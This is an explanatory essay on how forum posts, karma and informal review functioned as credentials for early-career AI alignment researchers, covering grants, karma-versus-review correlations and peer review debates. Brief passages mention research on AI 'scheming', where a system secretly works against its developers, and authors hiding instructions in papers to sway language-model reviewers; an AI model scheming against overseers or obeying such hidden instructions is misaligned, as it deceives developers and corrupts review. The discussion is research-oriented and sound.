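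Turner wrote the fullest account of how forum posts fitted into an early career. He was a doctoral student in computer science whose coursework and research on designing molecules left him little time for alignment. He still developed "whitelisting", a method that limits an AI system's side effects by giving it a list of permitted changes. He thought about it for perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months, often on walks or when he was bored in class.

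Turner developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, extended it for a statistics project, and posted it on LessWrong. A comment from "Abram", presumably Abram Demski of MIRI, described what Turner considered the method's most damaging flaw. Turner found a solution after about five hours on a flight, then spent another eight formalising it and making it presentable. The two posts won $2,500 in the prize's third round, and the judges especially liked the discussion the posts had started.

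In January 2019, Turner's next piece of work shared first place and won him $7,500. By then, CHAI (2019) was already describing him as a former intern, and he had recently worked with DeepMind's safety team. Two months later, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $30,000 so that he could spend less time teaching and more on alignment.

Habryka's explanation makes it possible to roughly separate the causes. He admired how Turner had taught himself on LessWrong by reviewing maths textbooks, asking readers what to study, and publishing his own ideas before finishing the standard background reading. But he doubted that Turner's research on side effects would lead to much progress, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about it. Without their support, he probably would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller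 one. He did not mention the prize.

Habryka was therefore persuaded by the posts that Turner worked in the right way, and by private references that the results were worth funding. The posts may also have helped Turner get the references, since the referees could read his work online. His doctoral position paid for most of his time before the grant. He had a supervisor, a stipend and an internship as well as a forum account, so somebody with only the account would be wrong to expect the same outcome.

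Wentworth's case is probably better evidence for the value of posting. The reader who suggested funding him after the August 2019 round followed AI safety mostly in public and had little access to private information. That November, Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* listed a $30,000 grant to Wentworth for a theory of abstraction, or how an agent can reason about the world without tracking every detail. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists another $35,000 for his independent research. The reader's suggestion came before both grants, but that doesn't prove the posts caused them, because he may also have had good references or a strong application.

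Hubinger's rise was faster, and harder to attribute to the forum. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on which he was lead author, made him well known in 2019. A commenter in the discussion that year believed he was already working with Christiano at OpenAI. By mid-2020 he was at MIRI and collaborating with Shimi, and in 2021 he was a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. The blog version of the paper brought his ideas to a wide audience. But Garrabrant had supervised the project, so Hubinger had the support of an established researcher before most readers had heard of him.

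### Did posting help people find mentors?

Mentoring a newcomer takes far more time than funding one. In the discussion after the prize ended, several people called the shortage of mentors a serious bottleneck, and one thought that most researchers able to mentor were already doing so. Money was unlikely to help much, because the same people were needed for research and for evaluating grants.

Kosoy offered about four hours a week to new researchers, especially those interested in her own agenda, but did not know how to reach them. Readers encouraged her to write a post. A newcomer who had been commenting on her work would have been well placed to take up such an offer, and Demski's comment shows that people could get useful criticism without any formal arrangement. The same discussion included a much more traditional suggestion, from the researcher Andrew Critch's blog, to use admission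 to Berkeley to screen people.

Online writers may also have been more isolated than other candidates. The fund had declined an application from one of the five people named in the 2019 discussion. That person had put little effort into the application, had no public posts until shortly before the discussion, and had no references because they didn't know many researchers. They posted online because it was one of the best ways to get feedback. People with knowledgeable colleagues can get feedback faster by asking them. Some of the people who most needed a forum record were probably also the least able to provide the references that often went with a grant.

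### The missing failures

The main weakness of this evidence is that people mostly write up successes. The fund's managers explained the grants they recommended, and the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Habryka himself thought funders gave little feedback to people they turned down. The applicant who explained their own rejection in the 2019 discussion is a rare exception.

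Published explanations of grants could easily mislead a newcomer. Suppose that 60 people with good forum records apply for grants and 6 succeed, while 40 people without such records apply and 8 succeed. Applicants without a forum record would be twice as likely to get funded, but a reader who saw six published explanations praising the applicant's posts might conclude that posting was an excellent strategy. Nobody has published the figures needed to rule out this possibility.

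Mowshowitz could have provided some of the missing information about the prize. He told readers to bother him if he had not written up his lessons from it within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one eventually looked through his posts and found no such write-up.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied the AI safety community from outside. They examined web forums and career advice as one part of it, alongside forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforced one another and held together several overlapping groups, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Members then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, which kept their ideas influential.

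Habryka ran the forum and recommended grants to people who wrote on it. Bergal wrote for an alignment newsletter and then joined the fund, where Hubinger later helped to judge applications. These overlapping roles made it easier for funders to find good work, but they also made a grant, a prize and praise on the forum less independent of one another than they looked.

### Competition for places by 2025

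Newcomers had more conventional routes into the field in 2025 than in 2018. Safety research had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, Naomi Saphra of Harvard told Transformer, and universities had no shortage of students. A degree could therefore show relevant competence, which it rarely could when the forum opened. Many alignment researchers still gathered on LessWrong, so employers and mentors could still come across people's posts there.

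Past employers seem to have mattered too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had recruited several researchers from leading AI companies, as well as former staff of effective altruist funding and careers organisations. Such experience is harder to get than a forum account, but an employer can check it with one phone call.

Competition had become much stiffer. The MATS mentoring programme's admission rate, for example, was nearly as low as Harvard's, which is about 4 per cent. If 20 of every 100 applicants to a programme with a 4 per cent admission rate had good forum records, it would have to reject at least 16 of them, even if it selected on forum records alone.

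## Did karma agree with later judgements of the same work?

LessWrong posts with more karma tended to do better in the annual review, but the connection was loose. A funder who chose between two posts by karma would quite often have picked the one reviewers later liked less. The published figures also mix alignment research with essays on psychology, charity and the pandemic.

### The 2018 review

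The simplest comparison comes from LessWrong's first annual review. Pace published the karma and review score of all 75 posts and offered at least $100 of his own money for good analyses, such as of how karma related to the vote. A reader found a correlation of *r* = 0.355 between karma and review score.

Imagine a graph with a dot for each post, its karma measured along the bottom and its review score up the side. The correlation coefficient *r* is 1 if all the dots lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if no straight line helps to predict the score from the karma. For karma *x* and review score *y*, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, the formula is:

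*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Posts with more karma tended to get higher review scores (*r* = 0.355). A straight line based on karma accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in those scores (0.355²).

One post, *Affordance Widths*, lowered this figure considerably. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.425. The post received a review score of about −140, and one of the organisers thought voters mainly didn't want its author in a book of the site's best writing. The correlation between karma and a post's rank, which is less affected by extreme scores, was 0.46.

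| Comparison | *r* | Variation accounted for | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the post with more karma also did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karma and review score | 0.355 | 13% | 0.14 to 0.54 | 62% |
| The same, without *Affordance Widths* | 0.425 | 18% | 0.22 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Karma and review rank | 0.46 | 21% | 0.26 to 0.62 | 65% |

The confidence intervals come from a standard method that converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. For the first row, *z* is 0.371. With 75 posts, its standard error is 1/√72, or 0.118, so the interval for *z* runs from 0.140 to 0.602. Converted back to *r*, the interval is 0.14 to 0.54. The intervals are approximate because the method assumes a random sample and roughly bell-shaped scores, and neither assumption is quite true here.

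None of the intervals includes 0, so karma and the review probably agreed to some extent. But the data fit anything from a weak connection to a fairly strong one, and the differences between the three rows mean very little.

The last column uses another formula for bell-shaped data, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. If a funder took random pairs of these posts and always chose the one with more karma, the chosen post would also be the one rated higher in the review in about 62 to 65 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the funder flipped a coin.

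### Why the figure could be too high or too low

Part of the agreement probably came from the same people voting twice. Voters in the first review needed at least 1,000 karma, so many of them must have been voting on LessWrong when the posts came out. If someone upvotes an essay because they enjoy the author's style and votes for it in the review for the same reason, the two scores agree, but a funder learns nothing new from the second.

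Differences in readership pushed the figure up too. Posts with more karma had stayed longer on the list of latest posts, so more of the voters had read them. In the review, about 71 per cent of possible votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one. A post's review score, like its karma, was a sum of votes, so a widely read post could outscore one that was just as good but that few voters had read.

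The selection of posts, by contrast, weakened the correlation. The vote covered only 75 posts, about one in twenty of those written in 2018, and most of the others probably had little karma and would have done badly in the review. But a comparison among the selected posts may be more useful to a funder. Applicants send their best posts, so the funder needs to know whether a post with 120 karma is likely to be better than one with 60, not whether both are better than one with 3.

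Noise in the review also lowered the figure. The typical post received 17 votes, and two or three people with moderately strong opinions could move it about 10 places. One voter used 465 of their 500 points on a vote of −30 against the post *Realism about Rationality*, which could have moved it down 20 places or more. For the first half of the voting period, the software mistakenly listed the posts with the fewest nominations first, which brought those posts 15 to 30 per cent more voters.

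But noise can't explain most of the disagreement. Suppose a second group of 59 voters would have produced rankings that correlated at only 0.6 with the first group's. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by √0.6, which raises it from 0.46 to 0.59. Karma would still account for only about a third of the variation.

Karma and the review may both have partly measured prestige, in which case even a very high correlation between them would be poor evidence that karma identified good research. The organiser who commented on *Affordance Widths* felt that the vote had ranked posts more by prestige than by truth or usefulness. This organiser thought prestige on LessWrong depended on those qualities, so the results were mostly sound, but expected any equally unpopular author to do about as badly, even with an important post. One suggested remedy was to replace the ranking with questions,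 such as whether a voter had thought about a post's ideas in the past year.

### Did popular posts attract extra votes?

The connection seemed to weaken among the most popular posts. One reader looking at the graphs saw a decent linear relationship up to about 150 karma and not much of a pattern above that. The reader suspected that people upvoted some posts because they already had a lot of karma, or that the site showed popular posts to more people.

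There are more mundane explanations. A member of the LessWrong team pointed out that until June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength, which might have exaggerated the scores of very popular posts. Another reader thought the relationship held all the way up apart from three outliers. A graph of 75 posts can't show which explanation is right, and an experiment that changes what voters see is much better evidence.

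Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site an artificial early vote in a large experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). An early upvote made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. An early downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The herding came partly from people changing their opinions and partly from more people voting, and its strength depended on the topic.

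If LessWrong's readers behave similarly, established authors have had a bigger advantage than the voting rules suggest. Their own votes started their posts at a higher score than a newcomer's, and seeing that score might have led readers to add more votes. This is speculative, since readers of a specialist site may be harder to sway than users of a news site.

*LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, tested in 2012 whether a comment claiming a vote affected a LessWrong post's karma. Another user had noticed that the first comment on high-scoring articles often began with "upvoted". Gwern opened a second account and recruited other authors. When one of them published a post, a coin flip determined whether a comment from that account would claim an upvote or a downvote. The comment gave a stock reason, such as "just enough math" or "not enough math", but nobody cast an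 actual vote. Gwern recorded the post's karma 30 days later.

The experiment was supposed to last a year, but Gwern lost interest by September and had data on only 17 posts. The 8 posts with a favourable comment averaged 44 karma, and the 9 with an unfavourable one averaged 21. One post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the favourable group averages 33.

Gwern compared the two groups with a test that uses only the order of the scores. The *p*-value was 0.11, meaning that if the comments made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11 times in 100. Without the popular post, the *p*-value was 0.20.

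A second analysis gave a far smaller *p*-value, but it used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the scores equals their average. In the favourable group the variance was about 1,290, nearly 30 times the average, so that *p*-value is much too small. Gwern still reasonably counted the experiment as some evidence of an effect, arguing that with so few posts only an enormous effect could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The results point in the same direction as the larger experiment, but they can't show how much of a typical post's karma came from herding.

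### Evidence from the EA Forum

The EA Forum, which runs on LessWrong's code, held a Decade Review in which users scored old posts from −9 to 9 by how valuable they had been. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the results with the posts' karma. He looked for the review's top 150 posts among the 371 posts with the most karma after the site adjusted for its growing readership. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47. Young called this a passing grade, although he also described his analysis as mediocre.

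The correlation is less reliable than it looks because more than half of the 150 posts were missing from the top 371, and Young gave each of them a karma rank of 1,000. A post whose true rank was 372 therefore counted the same as one whose true rank was 3,000. Assigning a rank of 500 or 2,000 instead would have changed the correlation.

The missing posts are probably more informative than the correlation. Somebody who read the 371 posts with the most karma would have missed over half of the posts on the review's list, even though that list was less than half as long.

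Young's explanation was that most voters aren't experts in most topics, so the posts that do well are ones an average member can understand and check. He expected this to favour broad subjects like community and spending over specific criticisms that are valuable but hard to verify. He proposed, among other solutions, letting people bet on the results of the next review and ranking posts by the resulting forecasts. This would give bettors a financial reason to consider what people will think of a post in a year, which voters currently have no particular reason to do.

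The Decade Review was an imperfect standard too. Young noted that it left out some very influential books and podcasts, and probably undervalued posts that were extremely useful to a small group. Much technical alignment work would fall into that category.

Vasco Grilo compared karma with estimates of research value rather than with votes. Nuño Sempere had estimated the value of the first ten winners of the EA Forum Prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit that puts blog posts and papers on the same scale. Across the eight posts in Grilo's sample, the correlation was about 0.4, with a *p*-value of 0.3. The same calculation as for the 2018 review gives an interval from −0.42 to 0.86, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, none, or a moderately negative one. The sample was also limited to prize-winning posts, and one person estimated their values.

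Grilo's more interesting result is that karma, by his estimate, understates large differences in value. His best-fitting equation for converting value into karma gave a particularly valuable paper 475 points, but he thought the right figure was more like 10,000, about 21 times as much. Karma can't easily reflect gaps this large because each reader can add only a few points to a post, however important they think it is. Two posts with 100 and 200 karma could be in the right order and still differ in value by a factor of 50, which a funder would need to know when dividing a budget.

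Neither comparison shows whether karma agreed with later judgements of alignment research. The EA Forum covers global health, animal welfare and the affairs of its own community, and most of its voters could not check a proof about logical uncertainty. LessWrong's 2018 review included only 20 posts about AI. If the correlation among those 20 were 0.46, its confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.75. A useful estimate would require several years of reviews and, preferably, Alignment Forum karma.

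### How the choice of voters changed the winner

Alignment Forum users and other LessWrong users sometimes preferred different posts. In the 2018 review, *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* ranked in the top ten of all posts when only Alignment Forum users' votes were counted, but it did not reach the top fifteen in the general vote. The post is about whether the smallest circuit that can do a task might contain a hidden part with goals of its own.

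There was a more striking difference in the review of posts from 2020, in which 211 users cast 2,877 votes on 121 posts. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* gives separate results for three overlapping groups:

| Voters | First place | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Microcovid | Very large |
| Users with at least 1,000 karma | *Draft report on AI timelines* | Small |
| Alignment Forum users | *Draft report on AI timelines* | Substantial |

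Microcovid was an online tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID from everyday activities. Ajeya Cotra's draft report was a long attempt to forecast when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world. Both groups could be right. One user valued Microcovid at many times what they had donated to it, and a person could believe that and still think the report was the more important research. But a funder who heard that a post had won the annual review would need to know which group had chosen it.

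Alignment Forum members' preference for the report is slightly surprising, because researchers had shown so little interest in ordinary AI forecasts in the survey before the forum's launch. Either their tastes had changed by the time of the vote, or the report was very different from an ordinary forecast.

The organisers tried giving users with at least 1,000 karma three times the weight of everyone else, and Microcovid still won. They considered awarding extra prize money to both posts.

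The groups agreed much more below first place. The top ten for all users and the top ten for those with at least 1,000 karma differed by one post. The year before, the organisers had found no major differences between the groups in either the top ten or the top 40 to 50. But according to *2019 Review*, 61 of that year's 88 voters had at least 1,000 karma, so the two lists were bound to be similar.

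Karma and the review also agreed fairly well about the most admired alignment posts. *Embedded Agents* came first in the 2018 review and *What failure looks like* came first in the 2019 review, and both were among the Alignment Forum's top-voted posts. Some of their karma may have come from people who read them because they won, but both were prominent before that.

### Did careful work get less karma?

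Steven Byrnes thought he got less karma for the posts he worked hardest on. He had recently spent about a month full-time on two posts about social status, which received 71 and 36 karma. He then wrote three posts in a few hours each, and they received 57, 60 and 121. The quick posts averaged 79 karma and the slow ones about 54.

Byrnes explained that a month of work usually produces a lot of boring technical detail, whereas a post he dashes off consists of stories, rants and wild speculation, which are more fun to read. He said he could write a long list of ways to get karma that would probably make a post less valuable, including using a clickbait title, joining a heated debate, repeating things that LessWrong readers already believe and not mentioning AI, because the front page ranked posts about AI lower by default. He thought the kind of rigour that academic reviewers like, such as a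 comprehensive literature review, reduced a post's karma.

The person Byrnes was answering had almost the opposite impression, that LessWrong rewarded visible effort even more than universities did and that a short post had virtually no chance of a high score. Byrnes checked the word counts of some posts and concluded that LessWrong didn't particularly reward length itself.

Five posts by one author are weak evidence, and a month of work can produce something that only 20 people need. But the organisers of the first annual review had similar worries about LessWrong as a whole. They wrote that votes and comments nudged authors towards clickbait and controversy, and that rigorous posts often got fewer comments because they left less to criticise. The review was partly meant to correct this, so some disagreement between karma and the review is a sign that it was working. A correlation close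 to 1 would have meant that a month of reviewing had changed almost nothing.

If Byrnes is right about literature reviews, people who write them will probably get less credit from voters than from readers who need them, such as the fund manager who praised one of Adam Shimi's reviews.

### Comparisons with reputation outside the site

All of these comparisons set a community's opinion against its own later opinion or against one member's estimates. A stronger test would compare forum scores with a reputation that the forum's voters had not produced. This is possible in mathematics because many users of MathOverflow, the question-and-answer site that inspired the 2015 forum's rules, also had academic careers.

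In *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community*, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2012) surveyed the community's more active users. About 82 per cent used their real names, and over 90 per cent had studied for a mathematics degree. A quarter had reached the rank of professor, but around 40 per cent had not published a single mathematics paper. One user gave his real name in the hope that a potential employer would see he had interesting things to say. Users' behaviour on the site suggested that building a reputation was an important incentive, though they did not report this in the survey.

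The same two psychologists had already compared users' reputations on and off the site in *Predicting the perceived quality of online mathematics contributions from users' reputations* (2011), and found only a moderate correlation. So a high score was an unreliable guide to a user's professional standing, even on a site full of professional mathematicians, where answers are often easier to check than alignment arguments.

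That doesn't necessarily mean the score was wrong. A graduate student might write excellent answers years before publishing anything important, and a famous professor might rarely use the site. The study also found that each kind of reputation independently predicted how highly readers rated a person's contributions. If a professor and a student had the same MathOverflow score, readers would, on average, rate the professor's next answer higher. The professor may write better answers, but readers could also be voting partly for a name they recognise, and these ratings can't separate the two effects.

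A score can also come to reflect activity other than research. ResearchGate, a social network for academics, gave its members a public "RG Score" that employers might have been tempted to use. Orduna-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2017), in *Do ResearchGate Scores create ghost academic reputations?*, examined 104 people with high scores and 73 Nobel prize winners, and followed four other authors week by week. High scores came mainly from asking and answering questions on the site, and getting one through publications alone seemed impossible. They concluded that nobody should mistake the score for academic reputation.

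Karma totals have the same weakness, because comments count towards them. A funder who wants to use karma at all would do better to look at an applicant's best three or four posts than at their total.

For alignment research, the obvious outside measure to compare with karma is citations in academic papers. Kirchner and four colleagues collected much of the data needed for this comparison in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from a preprint server. They used it to map the field's growth and main branches, but did not compare karma with citations. Nobody else seems to have published that comparison either.

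The dataset does show why such a comparison would be difficult. Kirchner and his colleagues sorted the field into five clusters. Most of the work in the cluster they called alignment foundations had appeared on the Alignment Forum, relatively few people wrote a large share of it, and it was poorly connected to the more applied clusters. An excellent post in this area might have very few citations in academic papers, because the people building on it were also publishing on the forum.

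A researcher could partly avoid this problem by looking only at posts that later became papers. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example, exists in both forms, so its karma could be compared with its citations by people with no connection to LessWrong. But that sample would leave out authors who had only posts to show a funder, who most needed karma to be reliable.

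## Could forum approval stand in for peer review?

Forum approval could replace part of peer review, but usually not the checking of details. A reviewer judges whether the work was worth doing and whether it was done correctly. Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum argued at length about the first question and spent much less time on the second.

A commenter drew this distinction below *Review AI Alignment posts*, in which Habryka suggested using LessWrong's annual review to judge alignment research. The commenter had the impression that academic reviewers generally answer both questions. Shah agreed that they do in principle, but said they usually concentrate on the details. They mostly judge importance by checking that a paper makes progress on a problem academics already care about and doesn't just repeat earlier work.

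Suppose somebody posts a method for detecting when an AI system is lying. Fifty members upvote it because they think the problem is important and the approach is promising. They could all have missed that the author tested the method on the same examples used to train it, so it might not work at all. The idea may still deserve the upvotes, but a funder about to pay the author to run experiments would want to know about the mistake.

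People gave more considered opinions in the annual review than they could with an upvote, but these were often about importance too. The Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* includes one author's estimate that a post had advanced an interpretability research agenda by between 0.1 and 4 months, a 40-fold range. Even if accurate, the estimate would not show whether the post's technical claims were right.

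### Habryka's proposal

Habryka made his proposal during the review of posts from 2021. Many people had told him that the field needed more review, and he was proud of the annual review, in which many people active in alignment voted. He thought it might serve as a test bed and "bandaid", and asked alignment researchers to review some of the 88 alignment posts that users had nominated. Alignment Forum voters' favourites included ARC's report on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, a mathematical post called *Finite Factored Sets*, and a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Habryka thought people might base new research on the top ten, so an undetected mistake in one of them could waste a lot of work.

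He had named Shah and Buck Shlegeris, who ran the nonprofit Redwood Research, among the people he had discussed this with. Both had doubts. Shah had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he considered unlikely. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, but would have found a discussion of the details more useful. He also thought that typical commenters on the two forums didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of machine learning papers. Shlegeris wrote only that he felt the same way about an Alignment Forum review.

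One commenter replied that a reviewer who is no better than the author can still help by making different mistakes. Suppose an author makes 100 errors in a first draft and catches 90 of them. A less careful reviewer, who catches only 60 per cent of errors, finds 6 of the remaining 10 if the two people's oversights are unrelated. A reviewer who learned the subject from the same posts as the author and has the same blind spots may find none. The argument works best when reviewers come from outside the author's circle, and volunteers on a forum often don't. Shah accepted that he had overstated his point, but still didn't expect the reviewers to catch much.

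A member of the LessWrong team suspected that Shah and Shlegeris could write good reviews but were busy and didn't think it would accomplish much. Shah answered that he had already written several technical reviews as forum comments in the previous six months, and that he also gave authors private feedback, usually on papers. He said making the private feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. If a private review takes 3 hours, a public one would take 30, and one for each of the 88 nominated posts would take 2,640 hours, or about 66 working weeks.

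Private feedback may well have been the more efficient way to improve research. Another researcher, who moved a public discussion with Alex Turner to private messages, estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have in long forum comments. But private feedback did little for an author's credentials, because a funder who didn't know to ask Shah couldn't tell a draft that had held up under three hours of his criticism from one that nobody had read.

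Shah wanted reviews of details because they helped him decide how far to trust a paper. Someone who has gone through the evidence can point out where it is stronger or weaker than it looks. Big-picture reviews rarely helped him do this because they usually repeated arguments he already knew. He guessed he had spent about six months in total debating such fundamental disagreements. Another participant thought the published dialogues with MIRI researchers had changed many readers' minds, but not really those of the people arguing.

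The LessWrong team member wondered whether people should check details soon after publication and judge importance a couple of years later. That would suit the annual review, but it would leave the checking to whoever happened to comment early. One critic of the site said that people mostly read a post within a couple of days, unless the moderators curated it or it got a huge number of upvotes. Commenters then often picked on one small point, and people argued about that and forgot the rest of the post.

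### Why many academics weren't impressed

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, thought a lack of rigour was damaging the field's reputation. In a forum comment that Transformer later quoted, he wrote that LessWrong had historically endorsed arguments that were basically wrong because they relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He said machine learning researchers saw this and concluded that people on LessWrong were at the peak of "mount stupid", meaning they were very confident but knew very little. He added that many of the arguments contained important intuitions that proper technical work could rescue.

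Forum users had noticed the weakness in this argument themselves. One of the Alignment Forum's collected reviews discusses the idea that maximising expected utility is "a vacuous constraint", because one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. A robot that only spins in circles, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 point for spinning and 0 for everything else. So one can't predict how an advanced AI will behave from the claim that it will maximise expected utility without also assuming something about what it values. But a machine learning researcher who had met only the confident version of the argument was unlikely to look for a review of it.

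In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) gave what he called a stylised account of a few conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues. The researchers first said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that people they didn't know might have valuable expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. Finally, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

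Krueger concluded that funders should require grantees to produce work that outsiders could read. He also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protected researchers from competition, because anyone who wanted to enter the area had to come and talk to them, and they didn't need to worry about a more skilled rival showing their work was obsolete. Readers objected that a newcomer could follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charged for access. One believed the researchers' stated reason, that academic formatting took more time than it was worth. That seems more plausible than a hidden wish to avoid rivals, though Krueger replied that the effect on competition was the same regardless of intent.

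The most useful evidence in the discussion came from someone who had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found the writing so loosely tied to code and mathematics that they couldn't even say it was wrong. A good forum record was almost worthless to these readers as a credential, because they didn't recognise the people whose approval it represented. A commenter who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning research had found academic papers incredibly frustrating as a student, but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand.

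### Rediscovered methods

Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, thought some forum authors believed they were making progress on work that peer reviewers would quickly demolish, because the authors had unknowingly duplicated existing research. Researchers in natural language processing made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability. According to Transformer, they were frustrated with eager newcomers who barely engaged with mainstream academic venues and tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

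A LessWrong reader had a similar reaction to discussions of "semiotic physics", which seemed to apply the study of complex dynamics to language models. The reader found the topic very interesting, but said people discussed it as though no one had thought of doing this before.

The forums' citation habits made such repetition more likely. The critic who complained about short attention spans also said that research posts routinely had no references or only a couple. Someone from a neighbouring field who knows the earlier paper can catch a rediscovery in minutes, but readers who have never heard of it can upvote the post without noticing the repetition.

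How much this matters to a funder depends on what the money is for. A student who independently reinvents a good method has shown real ability, and an employer might reasonably be impressed. But a funder paying for new knowledge has paid for something that was already published.

A related worry applies to research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Transformer quotes a paper comparing this research with ape-language research from about 50 years earlier, when scientists read too much into their animals' behavior. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of them were concerned about powerful AI, so they might be inclined to over-interpret the evidence. An author and a reviewer from this group are likely to miss the same errors, so sending the work to a conference would help only if the reviewers came from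 outside it.

### Was conference review any better?

Defenders of the forum could point out that conference review had serious problems too. One commenter on Habryka's proposal said that authors considered a wait of about four months good. The commenter added that few reviewers at existing venues were experts in alignment, so authors got complaints about distractions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences took about three months, which at the frontier of AI was "like three years in the rest of the world".

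Reviewing was also compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and more and more academics were handing the job to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, condemned this on its ethics page and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. An acceptance therefore didn't prove that an expert had read the paper closely.

A researcher who worked partly on neuroscience gave the best argument against Krueger. The researcher thought that, for some projects, getting the results into a machine learning conference would cut the amount of useful work by half or more, especially if the conference influenced the choice of topic. Peer review also didn't guarantee many readers. The researcher had sometimes read a published paper in detail, contacted its author, and been told that only close collaborators and the referees might ever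 have read it that carefully before.

The commenter who wrote for both kinds of venue replied that this researcher was unusually good at approaching strangers and already had a doctorate. Early-career people without one would struggle to be taken seriously unless they had a record that was easier for others to evaluate. Skipping conferences matters less for an established scientist with a long CV than for a self-taught newcomer, who may then have nothing that a hiring manager outside the community understands.

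Preprints were a possible compromise. An earlier LessWrong post had urged authors to put their work on arXiv, where researchers share papers before review. Some readers thought arXiv's moderators didn't want forum posts, or wanted them only after a lot of reformatting. Another reader found two papers on arXiv that clearly came from the alignment community and weren't especially polished in their formatting. The person who wrote for both kinds of venue had helped turn two pieces of forum work into preprints, including one on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim for it). Both had needed significant rewriting and expansion, which this person thought was clearly worthwhile. A preprint gets no formal review, but preparing one can force an author to fill gaps that forum readers would have accepted.

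Some of the disagreement may have been about timing. In a discussion of another of Krueger's posts, one commenter thought a highly novel idea didn't need to be rigorous at first, because its author mainly wanted to know whether it was promising and where it confused people. Formal definitions or experiments were needed once there was a large literature and everyone was talking past each other. The commenter thought much of the writing on mesa-optimisation, the subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had reached that point. On this view, a forum is a good place for an idea only in its early stages.

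The economist Robin Hanson had argued that amateurs lose their early lead because they rely on informal conversation and choose people through personal connections instead of open competitions. Somebody replied that Hanson was a bad example, since he had about 100 academic publications and 3,000 blog posts, and the blog posts were obviously his larger contribution. But because of the publications, readers could judge his blog knowing that he could meet academic standards when he wanted to.

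### What reviewers caught in three cases

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to review forum posts as thoroughly as a journal would. They wanted to know how many easy improvements a reviewer could find by treating the review as part of the job, whether any alignment researcher could give useful feedback on any other's work, and which kinds of review were useful. Their *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* (2021) examined a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten).

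The reviewers wrote that the post's relevance seemed to depend on whether people could plausibly get that much computing power within a short time. In the comments on the *Review*, Kokotajlo thanked them for their work but said the post didn't assume this and that he didn't believe it. He was using the framework of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which first estimates how much extra computing power a transformative system would need with the knowledge of 2020, and then projects from there.

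A made-up example shows why he was right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that 12 extra orders of magnitude of computing power would be enough for transformative AI, including a 20 per cent chance that 6 would be enough. The post persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 80 per cent. If the second rises in proportion, it becomes 32 per cent. If the reader expects 6 extra orders of magnitude to be available by 2040, their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by then also rises from 20 to 32 per cent, even though nobody is close to having a trillion times more computing power.

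One of the organisers of LessWrong's annual review later agreed that the reviewers' description was unfair. So three people trying to imitate peer review had misread the central argument, and the author corrected them in public. A journal author can also answer a reviewer, but readers may never see the answer if the editor sides with the reviewer. The exchange also showed that the post gave readers less reason to change their minds if they doubted that methods like today's would be the first to produce advanced AI.

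Other readers found a more serious gap. One said the post's imaginary systems were "too fun for their own good" and that a single sentence could have replaced them with little loss. Kokotajlo later conceded that he had spent little or no time arguing that these systems would transform the world, and had left that to the reader's intuition. He said the arguments existed and drew on trends in how AI improves with scale. Forum readers caught this gap in the details, but reviewers had given the post an unusual amount of attention.

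A decision theory paper by Abram Demski had a more conventional review. It appeared in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference of ILIAD, an organisation for mathematical alignment research. Demski asked when an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's ideas, would choose to keep following it. According to his abstract, the first proofs on this question were published only in 2025, after people had discussed the theory for 16 years. Those proofs needed strong assumptions, which Demski was trying to improve on.

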